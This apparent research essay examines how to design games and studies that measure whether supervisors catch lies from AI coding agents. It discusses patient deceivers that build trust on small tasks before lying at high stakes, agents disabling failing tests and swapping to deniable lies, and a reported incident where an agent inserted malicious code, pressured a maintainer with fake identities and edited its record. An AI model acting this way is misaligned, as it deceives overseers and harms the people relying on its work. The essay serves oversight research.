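Suppose the coding agent's supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is hostile. A friendly agent always answers honestly, and a hostile one answers a routine question honestly with probability q. By Bayes' rule, after n honest answers, the probability that the agent is hostile is

0.2 × qⁿ / (0.2 × qⁿ + 0.8)

If a hostile agent lies 30% of the time, q is 0.7. Five honest answers then reduce the supervisor's suspicion from 20% to 0.0336 / 0.8336, or about 4%. If a hostile agent never lies about small matters, q is 1 and suspicion stays at 20%, no matter how many honest answers the agent gives on them.

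The supervisor may not know which kind of hostile agent she might face. The last column of the table assumes that half of the hostile agents lie 30% of the time and the other half never lie on small matters.

| Honest answers so far | Enemies lie 30% of the time | Enemies never lie on small matters | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 20% | 12.7% |
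| 10 | 0.7% | 20% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 20% | 11.1% |

In the mixed case, suspicion never falls below 11.1%, because honest answers rule out careless enemies but not patient ones. The difference between the two matters most when a large decision arrives. After five honest answers, a supervisor who assumes that enemies lie at a steady 30% would put the chance of a lie at 4% × 30%, or 1.2%. If enemies save their lies for large decisions, the chance is 20%. The same five answers are consistent with both figures, so her estimate depends on what she assumes about hostile agents.

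A common precaution is to start an adviser on small tasks and raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives a reason for this, using a model where the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes that grow, because the prospect of larger decisions later gives a biased receiver a reason to behave well now. But good behaviour builds a reputation in the model only because a biased receiver sometimes gives in to temptation early; otherwise, behaving well at small stakes would not be evidence that a receiver is unbiased.

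Friendly agents also make mistakes, so a false answer doesn't prove that an agent is hostile. If a friendly agent is wrong 5% of the time and a hostile one 30%, a single false answer raises the probability that an agent is hostile from 20% to 60%. A hostile agent that gave false answers only 5% of the time would look just like a friendly one. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is unreliable, and shows that an opportunist can mislead a market repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

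An honest adviser may also have a reason to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but may still hide a true opinion because a biased adviser would say the same thing. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. An honest coding agent might likewise avoid recommending that an obsolete test be deleted, since an agent trying to hide a fault would also recommend deleting it. A supervisor who punishes anything that looks suspicious could therefore see fewer suspicious recommendations but get worse advice.

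### How shuffled items hide a costly lie

In the typical experiment in Bond and DePaulo's collection, judges heard each speaker only once, so no speaker could build a reputation. Collecting many statements from one speaker would not solve this if researchers then treated each statement as a separate item.

Suppose researchers collect 100 reports from one coding agent. Ninety-nine are true reports about small changes, and one is a false report about the billing program, where an error does as much damage as 200 errors in small changes. The researchers shuffle the reports and give each reader 16. About 84% of the readers won't see the lie. The others will see it without knowing that it followed a long run of honest work or that it was the agent's first important task.

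A reader who believes every report judges 99% of them correctly. If the researchers weighted each report by how serious an error would be, the same reader would score only 33% (99 out of 299). Weighting fixes the score, but readers still don't see what came before the lie, and they need that to learn that an agent's honesty on small tasks may not extend to large ones.

Weighting all periods equally can make the more harmful adviser look more honest. In the first five periods of Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the patient enemy tells the truth 80% of the time. An enemy who lies immediately and then sends true and false messages at random tells the truth only about 40% of the time. But this second enemy does much less damage to a receiver who expects lies at a steady rate.

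### Receivers in the laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel tested their game on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. In the main version, eight people played hostile senders, two computer programs played friendly ones, and ten people were receivers. Receivers knew that a fifth of senders were programs that always told the truth and that human senders lied half the time on average. They didn't know what the human senders stood to gain. Each group played five games, with new partners every time.

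Human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the important period in 28% of games, twice the equilibrium rate. Senders who did this earned an average of 361 points out of a possible 900 over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 292.

A sender who had not lied in the first four periods was about as likely to be a person preparing to lie as a truthful program (roughly 112 games against 100). The fifth message was so false about half the time, but the average receiver acted as if the chance were about 29%, almost the same as in the fourth period. Among receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% never became more cautious, even in the fifth period. Another 24% grew more trusting through the fourth period, then became more cautious in the fifth. This cautious group earned about 80 points more over the five periods.

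The receivers' mistake was to treat the important period like any other, rather than to trust too much in general. In the first four periods, they trusted clean records less than they should have, and even after 15 or 18 true messages, they allowed at least a 6% chance that the next one was false.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with a kind of naive reasoning. A naive receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but assumes that human senders lie half the time in every period. Here is how likely naive receivers and equilibrium players would think a lie is, if they have seen none so far:

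| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (counts five times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive receiver | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Receiver in equilibrium | 39% | 31% | 20% | 8% | 35% |

The results fit a population in which about three-quarters of players reason crudely and a quarter reason strategically. Ettinger and Jehiel chose that proportion to match how often senders waited, so that match is expected. The same proportion also roughly fits how receivers behaved, and how senders behaved when friendly programs were rarer, which is better evidence.

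After a single lie, receivers almost ignored the sender. Their decisions were an average of 0.475 away from each message, where 0.5 would mean ignoring it completely. This was reasonable, because a lie proved that the sender was not one of the programs. Their reaction is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat an adviser who might have made an honest mistake.

A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the software required each human sender to send 9 to 11 false messages over the 20 periods, so a sender who began honestly had to lie more later. In another version, the game ended after the fifth period and had no quota. Senders then used the patient tactic in only 5% of games, although equilibrium theory predicted no change. Ettinger and Jehiel admit that their own explanation doesn't fit this version either. Since they removed the quota and the last 15 periods together,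 we can't tell which had encouraged senders to wait.

Everyone in this experiment knew that the trustworthy advisers were also machines. A person taking advice from an AI system has no such guarantee, and may begin with more suspicion or less.

### The feedback that receivers need

Receivers in the laboratory learned the truth after every period without having to check. A supervisor has to check, and an unchecked answer cannot count toward the five honest answers in the Bayesian calculation. If she checks a random quarter of the agent's reports, she needs about 20 reports to learn as much as she would from five checked ones.

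The type of feedback also matters. Ettinger and Jehiel gave receivers an accurate average lie rate, but it did not show when the lies occurred. A published score showing that 95% of a model's statements are truthful has the same weakness. A supervisor would learn more from separate error rates for routine and important tasks, though important tasks may be too rare to give a reliable rate.

Direct experience of the tactic helped receivers resist it. In the last two games of the main version, 30% of receivers who had already been fooled by a patient liar drew back in the important period, compared with 3% of those who had never met one. In another version, where receivers also knew what the human senders would earn, 57% of those who had met a patient liar drew back across all five games, compared with 16% of those who had not. There, the patient tactic beat the alternatives in the first two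 games but had no clear advantage in the last three. Knowing the sender's motive seems to have helped receivers understand what had happened to them.

Feedback works less well when liars can choose lies that it won't expose. In a market experiment, Villeval and her co-authors found that concern for reputation did not stop people from lying, but led them to replace detectable lies with deniable ones. A coding agent could likewise stop claiming that a test passed and instead say that it saw "no obvious problems", which is much harder to disprove.

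### Memory in The Traitors

Language models need some record of earlier events to judge others by their reputation. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) presents a game like Mafia in which each AI player keeps notes on the others' behaviour, its own suspicions and alliances, and past events. The software adds these notes to the player's instructions at every turn. Three of the ten players are traitors, who remove a faithful player each night before the day's vote.

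Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for all ten players. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived, and 10% of the faithful players' votes went to traitors. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, 33% of traitors survived, and about 55% of the faithful players' votes went to traitors. Curvo concludes that skill at deception may be growing faster than skill at detecting it.

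GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse than guessing. A random vote would hit a traitor 38% of the time on the first day (three of the eight other players) and half the time on the second day if all three traitors were still there. This could be because the traitors are persuasive or because the faithful players follow the first accusation they hear. Games where every player is the same model can't separate these explanations, and there are no human results for comparison. Curvo describes the runs as a proof of concept.

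The memory had little chance to affect GPT-4o's games, since the survival figures imply that eight of the ten ended after two votes and the other two after three. The experiment had no version without memory, and nothing carried over from one game to the next. Traitors also had to hide their role from the first day, whereas an enemy in Sobel's model can stay helpful for a long time. The game therefore tests whether models can spot a liar quickly, not whether they know when to stop trusting someone with a good record.

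One of Curvo's measures of trust is also hard to interpret. Players changed their vote between rounds 84–97% of the time, but this may not mean their trust was volatile. The player with the most votes leaves the game, so everyone who voted for that player has to choose someone else in the next round.

The way a system stores suspicion can prevent reputations from forming. In the Werewolf games that Agarwal and colleagues ran, the updating rule would reduce a lie's weight to about 0.2% after five more statements. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers, by contrast, held a single lie against the sender for the rest of the game.

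### Reading the whole record in order

A researcher could avoid the problems of shuffled items by showing readers an adviser's whole record in order, with the stakes marked. This would recover much of what the repeated game shows. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers couldn't ask questions, and they had the history of true and false messages on their screens. A reader who saw the same history up to the fifth message would have nearly the same evidence, and would probably trust the adviser too much for the same reason. The researcher would have to stop the record before the lie, because readers who had seen it could easily tell that the adviser had been truthful earlier only to gain trust.

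A complete, ordered transcript can't show what an adviser would do in a situation that hasn't come up. If the transcript ends after four routine tasks, an honest adviser and a deceptive one waiting for a better opportunity will have left identical records. A live game has the same problem if the deceiver never has anything worth lying about.

Live play is useful when the enemy decides when to lie by watching the receiver, because a live receiver's caution might deter a lie, whereas a reader's caution cannot deter one already in the transcript. When Ettinger and Jehiel made the fifth period count ten times as much as the others, the share of senders who waited until then to lie fell from 28% to 19%, although theory predicted a rise. The share of receivers who drew back rose from 24% to 30%. They suggest that the higher stakes put receivers on their guard and that senders anticipated this.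 The changes are small, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Many judges and many copies

The Paris receivers did not share senders' reputations with each other. A sender who had deceived one receiver met the next with a clean record, so every receiver had to learn from their own losses. If receivers shared what they knew, a sender caught in one lie could lose the trust of all of them.

Suppose ten supervisors use the same adviser, and each has a 20% chance of discovering any lie it tells her. If it lies to all ten, the chance that at least one finds out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Sharing records would then protect the others from its next lie. If it lies to only one supervisor, about one very important matter, the chance of discovery is still 20%.

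Sharing can also make misplaced trust spread faster. If ten supervisors pool five honest answers each, their record of 50 would practically rule out an enemy that lies 30% of the time, but it is no evidence against one that never lies on small matters. That enemy can now exploit the trust of all ten, and each may feel reassured because the other nine have had no trouble.

We usually know whose reputation is at stake with a human adviser, but an AI model's name may refer to a set of trained weights, to those weights with a particular set of instructions, or to one running copy with its own memory. In *RogueAI*, the truthful agent and the deceptive one both ran on GPT-4.1, so players could not have used a good record for the model to decide which agent to trust. Evidence about one copy's honesty applies to another only if the two share whatever makes them honest or dishonest.

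Replacing a model raises a similar problem. Suppose five honest answers have lowered the supervisor's suspicion of the old version to 4%, and the developer then releases an update under the same name. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version has the same motives, and would otherwise start again at 20%, her suspicion should be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12%. Because the name hasn't changed, she could easily leave it at 4%.

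Copying also changes what an adviser stands to lose by deceiving someone. A copy that will shut down after one task has no reputation of its own to protect, much like a Diplomacy player on the last turn. If it cares about other copies, the risk of ruining their reputation might deter it. But it might also accept getting caught if the deception sufficiently advanced a goal they all share.

The supervisor can also give a copy of the agent the important task in a harmless setting before trusting the original with it, which she couldn't do with Vincent. But a patient enemy would behave well in that rehearsal if it could tell that nothing was at stake.

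## Designing games whose results carry over to supervision

Researchers designing a test of oversight should start from the work they want to predict. In 2026, much of that work is reading logs after an AI agent has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers talked most about reviewing output afterwards and rarely watched an agent work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since. The researchers suspect that developers could skip live monitoring because they gave their agents small, quick tasks, and that reason would be weaker for longer tasks.

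OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after the fact. According to IT Brief Australia, the company's automated monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in five months and sent human reviewers about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

A static study may match this work more closely than a live game, provided readers get complete logs and the tools to check them. Readers should also be free to take the shortcuts that real reviewers take. Some of the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and an agent that disables a failing test exploits that habit.

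Other supervision involves more contact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, monitoring during a task, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have shown themselves reliable, which would suit a patient deceiver very well. Different kinds of work call for different tests:

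| Supervisor's work | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Reviewing finished logs | Static study with complete logs and the tools to check them |
| Reviewing alerts from an automated monitor | Static study with the mix of cases that the monitor passes on |
| Questioning an agent before approving an action | Live game in which the judge chooses the questions |
| Negotiating with an agent that works for someone else | Live game with conflicting pay-offs |
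| Relying on one agent for weeks | Repeated live game in which the stakes vary |

In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August. To find out how often other maintainers would refuse, researchers would need a deceiver that can answer objections and try again.

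### Four groups of judges

Suppose researchers want to know how well supervisors catch false reports from a coding agent, and why. They could assign people at random to four groups, with the same jobs and the same share of false reports in each. The accuracies here are invented:

| Group | What the judges do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Live judges | Question the agent freely | 70% |
| Matched readers | Read the records of the live judges' games | 66% |
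| Script readers | Read chats in which every agent got the same fixed questions | 58% |
| Masked judges | Question the agent freely, but the agent cannot see their suspicion | 76% |

The live judges did 12 points better than the script readers, but only 4 of those points came from taking part. The matched readers never spoke to the agent, yet they did 8 points better than the script readers because the live judges' questions had drawn out useful evidence. A researcher who compared only the live judges with the script readers might therefore wrongly conclude that supervisors have to question agents themselves.

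The 4-point difference can be attributed to participation only if live judges and matched readers have the same information, time and pay. The readers must not see the live judge's verdict, and if the live judge could see how long each reply took, the readers should see that too. Even then, the 4 points combine several effects. A live judge can follow up her own doubts, which should help her, but she also has to think of the next question while reading the last answer.

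The 8-point effect of questioning assumes that the free and scripted chats are about equally long and that the agents in both were equally capable. It is also a net effect, because free questions draw out evidence but reveal the judge's suspicions to the agent. The games with masked judges help separate these two effects. If matched readers lose as many points as live judges when the agent adapts, and scripted questions provoke no adaptation, then free questions add 8 + 6 = 14 points before subtracting the loss from adaptation. Researchers could check this by recruiting readers for the masked games too, who should score 72% if these assumptions hold.

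The 6-point effect of adaptation depends on how the researchers hide the judge's suspicion. A program could rewrite each question in neutral words, so that "Why on earth did you touch the tests?" becomes "Did you change any tests?" Rewriting may also make questions clearer, which would raise accuracy for an unrelated reason. The live judges' questions should therefore go through a similar program that rephrases them but keeps the tone. A neutral question about the tests still reveals what the judge is checking, so the full effect of adaptation could be larger than 6 points.

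Honest agents can also react badly to suspicion. If the masked judges do better mainly because honest agents sound less defensive, the 6-point gain has little to do with deceivers. Researchers should report accuracy on lies and on truths separately for every group.

Small differences need many games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two independent groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

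n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements, where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. The naive 12-point comparison would need about 250 per group. Questioning would need about 570, adaptation 850 and participation 2,130. Comparing each matched reader with the live judge of the same game would lower the last figure, because some games are easy or hard for both.

### Why 2,500 judgements may be worth 1,000

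The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but those of several people reading the same transcript aren't, because all of them can see any slip the agent makes in an answer and all of them will probably struggle if it makes none.

Suppose m readers judge each transcript, and the correlation between two readers' results on the same transcript is ρ. A correlation of 0 means their successes are unrelated, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The judgements are then worth about

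total judgements / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With four readers per transcript and a correlation of 0.5, 2,500 judgements are worth 2,500 / 2.5, or 1,000. In the Turing-test comparison, which also had about four readers per transcript, the agreement between readers and the original interrogators implies a correlation of roughly 0.3. At that level, 2,500 judgements would be worth about 1,300.

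Adding more readers per transcript soon stops helping. The 2,500 judgements in the example come from 625 transcripts. With 100 readers per transcript, there would be 62,500 judgements, but they would give only about as much information as 1,240 independent ones. The researchers would learn much more from 2,500 games with one reader each.

Judgements by the same reader are also correlated, since some readers are more accurate or more trusting than others. The correlation may be small, but it applies to every transcript the reader judges. If each reader judges 50 transcripts, a correlation of 0.02 means those 50 judgements give only about as much information as 25 independent ones.

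Whether the result carries over to other systems depends most on the variety of deceivers. If one model with one set of instructions played every game, the study tested a single deceiver, however many people judged it. A study with 20 different deceivers playing 50 games each would be a better guide to the next model than one with 1,000 games against the same deceiver.

### Base rates and false accusations

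A study with a realistically low rate of lies needs many more judgements. To estimate accuracy on lies to within about 5 percentage points, researchers need about 385 judgements of lies. That takes 770 judgements in total when half the reports are false, but 7,700 when only 5% are. If each judge sees 20 reports at the 5% rate, about 36% of the judges will see no lies.

Researchers could run most games with an even split of lies and truths, and a smaller set with lies at the realistic rate. If judges are about as accurate on lies in both sets, Park and Levine's formula can convert the overall score to the realistic rate. If judges catch a smaller share of lies when lies are rare, only the results from the smaller set should count as a prediction. A study of people who review alerts should copy the mix of cases in their queue, though a real queue can be partly artificial. For example, many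 of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from its own staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A judge also needs a reason not to accuse everyone. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hidden-role game in which five language models play cards to complete a mission. Each secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector who sabotages the mission. In one version of the scoring, cooperators gain 5 points for accusing a defector and lose 5 for accusing another cooperator.

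Suppose catching a lie is worth G and rejecting honest work costs L. A judge should then reject a report when the probability that it is false exceeds

L / (G + L)

With 5 points on each side, the threshold for objecting is 50%. For a supervisor who loses 20 times as much from a missed lie as from an unnecessary check, it is 1/21, or about 5%. Someone who had practised with the first pay-offs would be much too reluctant to object as a supervisor. The pay-offs in the game should therefore have the same ratio as the real losses, even if the amounts are tiny.

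Honest players should sometimes look guilty. In the card game, players can't fully control which cards they get, so even five cooperators who play as well as possible have about a 9% chance of producing enough sabotage cards to make it look as if one of them is a defector. A coding study could include honest agents that disable a test because it is obsolete. Otherwise, judges could score perfectly by suspecting every agent that touched a test. Some group games should also have no deceiver, so that players can't succeed just by picking whoever seems most unusual.

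### Incentives and practice

Badly chosen rewards can remove the deception from a game. Olson and colleagues found that, unless the rewards were set carefully, the best strategy could be to cooperate every time, end the mission after one round and accuse nobody. They searched for combinations of rewards that made both roles worth choosing.

People usually play for money, and honest players should earn some of it for being believed, since an honest agent's developer also wants its work accepted. It is less clear how points affect a language model's choices. When Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, most of the models they tested changed their choice of role only a little, which is reasonable because the better choice stays the same. Some models responded more when only the reward for accusing a defector rose.

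Both sides need practice. A first-time judge who faces a model trained on thousands of games is a poor stand-in for a reviewer with a year's experience. Olson and colleagues made later missions worth more points because the players had learned the game by then. A study with human judges could report accuracy for each round, so that readers can see whether the judges were still improving.

Too much feedback can make judges unrealistically good, since real supervisors rarely learn the truth after every verdict. One group of judges could receive full feedback and another only the feedback they would get on the job. Comparing the groups' results would also show whether better feedback is worth providing.

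Judges who practise against one deceiver may learn only its habits, so the final test should include deceivers that nobody used to develop the game or train the judges. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns about the same problem with automated lie detectors, which can learn to recognise a feature of the scenario that happens to accompany lying. It suggests testing them on related games or variations of the original. If a developer might train the real system against its monitor, one of the unseen deceivers should have had similar training.

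### Knowing who lied

To score judges, researchers must know which statements were lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests instead giving a lie detector to some players and checking whether they win more often, which doesn't require labeling any statements. The players would have to be equally good liars, and winning would have to depend heavily on lying. Among Us would be a poor choice because crewmates usually won by finishing their tasks.

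Even a complete transcript may not settle which statements are lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two language models that gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. Training had given one of them that goal, so its denial was false, while the other model's was true. Only someone who knew how the researchers had trained the models could tell which was which.

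Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: the conversation contains the fact, for example in the output of a test; the model gives a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure to lie; or the model's training required it to learn the fact.

The output of a test is the easiest evidence to use in a study of supervision. A program can record whether the agent disabled a test, and researchers can compare the record with what the agent told the judge. But such a study covers only lies about recorded facts. An agent that says it was "fairly sure" the test was obsolete may be lying about its confidence, which researchers can't confirm from a log.

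### Consent and debriefing

People behave differently when they know that someone may lie to them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), a proposal for testing defences against impersonation in calls, suggests hiding staged attacks among people's routine work. It notes that this raises problems of consent, and that knowing about the test could make people better or worse at stopping the attacks. A study should therefore state what its participants knew.

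One compromise is to ask staff to agree to receive some staged false reports over the next three months, without telling them how many or when. Once everyone has finished, the researchers reveal which reports were staged and let anyone withdraw their data. If the researchers did this sooner, the first participants to finish would warn the rest.

People outside the study can't consent to it. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, which let one of them contact real people. A game with a capable deceiver should run on a closed network where the deceiver can reach only consenting participants.

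### What is known about transfer

The most direct test of transfer would measure the same supervisors twice, once in a game and once in their ordinary work with staged false reports mixed in. If those who did well in the game also caught more of the staged reports, the game would be useful for choosing or training supervisors. Most existing evidence is less direct, and some is discouraging. For example, the graduate students who learned to judge interviews about cheating lost all their gains when the case changed to a mock robbery.

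Olson and colleagues criticise earlier tests of language models based on Among Us, Avalon and Diplomacy. Strategy guides to such games are common online, so a model may do well by repeating advice from its training data. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a game as a space where players suspend the normal social rules, which game designers call the "magic circle".

To reduce these problems, the card game has new rules and comes in ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and a police force, which change the story but not the rules. Across more than 1,000 games with 12 models, the theme made a large difference to some models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 76% of the time in the fantasy theme and at least 98% of the time in eight of the other nine. The exception was a crime theme, which reverses the moral meaning of the roles.

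The effect of the theme also varied by model. Google's Gemma 3 27B cooperated 85% of the time in the fantasy theme, 12% in the police theme, and 100% in the insurance theme. The realistic themes differed so much from each other that no single correction could turn a fantasy result into a prediction about realistic work.

These numbers measure how often models chose a dishonest role, but not whether a person would have caught them, because only language models played. The hospital and police themes are also still games with points, and nobody compared how the models behaved in them with how they behave at work. Olson and colleagues' results support the criticism of earlier games better than they support the claim that their own game avoids the problem.

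Automated lie detectors provide more encouraging evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 28 kinds of data, including text games of Among Us, conversations in which the researchers pressed a model to lie, and false answers to follow-up questions. The researchers then tested the probes on agents that secretly worked on a second task while doing their assigned job. The best probes identified the harmful steps slightly better than language models that read what the agents had done.

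So training on artificial lies can help a detector recognise sabotage in a different setting. But games supplied less than a fifth of the training data, so they explain little of this result. The agents in the test were also following instructions when they pursued the second task, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial. For one set of tests, they had to ask the model specifically about a hidden side task to avoid too many false alarms. A supervisor who didn't know what to look for might not think to ask that. A human judge also can't read activations, so the probes' success is weak evidence about what people would learn from a game.

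### Measuring prevented harm

Transfer would matter less if studies measured the outcome that supervision is for. Ho and colleagues argue that recognising a fake caller is useful only if it stops the victim from sending the money. They propose two main measures:

attack prevention rate = attacks stopped before the victim complies / all attacks

benign pass-through rate = honest interactions that proceed without needless interruption / all honest interactions

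A defence that interrupts everyone would score well on stopping attacks and terribly on letting honest interactions through. Even good scores on both can mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. In one of their examples, 100 of 100,000 interactions are attacks. If a defence stops 90% of the attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions through, only about 8% of its interruptions are justified.

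Some attacks fail without any defence, so Ho and colleagues recommend a control group. Suppose researchers run 100 coding jobs in which the agent's report is false. With a supervisor asking questions, the faulty code stays out of the product in 80 jobs. With no supervisor, automatic checks keep it out in 65, so the supervisor has prevented harm in only 15.

Timing also affects the score in this study. A supervisor who recognised a lie ten minutes after approving the code would get no marks, although a detection study would give full marks. A supervisor who always reran the tests before approving the code would score well. To improve their scores, supervisors would have to find good checks, which may carry over to real work more easily than a feel for how one deceiver talks.

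Ho and colleagues haven't built a benchmark or shown that their measures predict real losses, but they cite a case in which a caller impersonated a Ferrari executive and the recipient stopped the attack by asking about something they should both have known. Their proposal fits a coding agent better than a phone call in one respect, because researchers can often check automatically whether faulty code reached the product.

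### When the rules permit lying

One objection to all these games is that nobody is really being dishonest. An agent that lies because the rules tell it to is playing its part, like a poker player who bluffs. Candussio and colleagues make this explicit by calling the deception in *RogueAI* "licensed".

The objection is right that games that permit lying can't show how often a system will lie outside them. An agent that deceives people when told to may be entirely honest at work, and one that refuses to lie in a game may still mislead a supervisor about a task it has failed.

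Games in which an agent is told to lie can still measure how well judges detect particular lies. A supervisor who reads "All tests pass" sees the same words whether the agent is playing a role or protecting itself. How well the results carry over to supervision depends on whether the assigned lies resemble, in content, timing and skill, the lies an agent tells for its own reasons. An agent told to deceive might make its story too elaborate, while one with its own reason to lie might change only a single detail. The judges also differ from supervisors, because people who have agreed to play a lying game expect lies.

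Real cases aren't always easy to classify. AISI doesn't yet know when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. Whatever the agent believed, the maintainer faced the same malicious code and pressure.

Researchers could test the objection by collecting lies that agents tell without being instructed to. AISI's agent deceived people in this way while pursuing a hard task, which in some runs it wrongly believed it couldn't solve within the rules. In a closed environment, researchers could give agents very hard coding jobs, reward finished work and keep the runs in which an agent misreports what it did. If this happens in 2% of runs, collecting 200 such lies would take about 10,000 runs, but no judge would have to be present during them. The researchers could save each agent's state when it reports, then have live judges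 question it from that point.

Other judges would question agents that had been told to lie about the same jobs. If the judges caught both kinds of lie about equally often, these licensed games would be a reasonable and much cheaper substitute. If they caught far fewer of the unrequested lies, scores from licensed games would overestimate how well judges catch such lies.

### Recording games and retiring the records

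Live games take up many hours of people's time. Comparing live and masked judges needs about 1,700 games, or some 570 hours of judges' time at 20 minutes per game. Using human deceivers would double the total hours. Money can be a limit even when no people play. Olson and colleagues left out the strongest models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, because of the cost, and those may have been the best deceivers.

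Live play is also hard to repeat. A second team would have different judges, who would ask different questions and get different answers. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. An AI deceiver can restart from a saved point, but a judge who has seen how the game ends can't judge it again without that knowledge.

Recording every game would spread the expense of running it over several uses, since the same records could serve matched readers, a new automated monitor and a training course for reviewers. The records should include the whole conversation in order, because isolated statements lose useful context. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) reports that a language model got better at spotting deceptive statements in hidden-role games when it also saw earlier messages, though older kinds of text classifier did not improve.

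Besides the words exchanged, a good record would contain the agent's actions, the time of each message, what each party could see, the pay-offs, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model. It should also keep deleted and edited messages. When someone publicly challenged the code from AISI's agent, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so anyone who saved only the final version of the page would have missed the evidence. Participants' consent to the study would need to cover this reuse.

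Even when new, the records can't show how the deceiver would have answered a question that the original judge didn't ask, or how it would adapt to a new kind of judge. They also stop being a fair test for a monitor trained on them and for reviewers who have seen the answers.

For other purposes, the records gradually become less useful as deceivers learn to avoid the old cues and supervisors' work changes. Researchers could check for this by playing some new games with current models every few months and giving the new and old records to similar readers. If readers were right about 74% of 200 old games but 62% of 200 new ones, with one reader per game, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the researchers should stop using the old records to predict how well people can supervise current systems. They would need to decide what size of gap matters before seeing the results, because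 new games are expensive and they would be tempted to keep the old ones.
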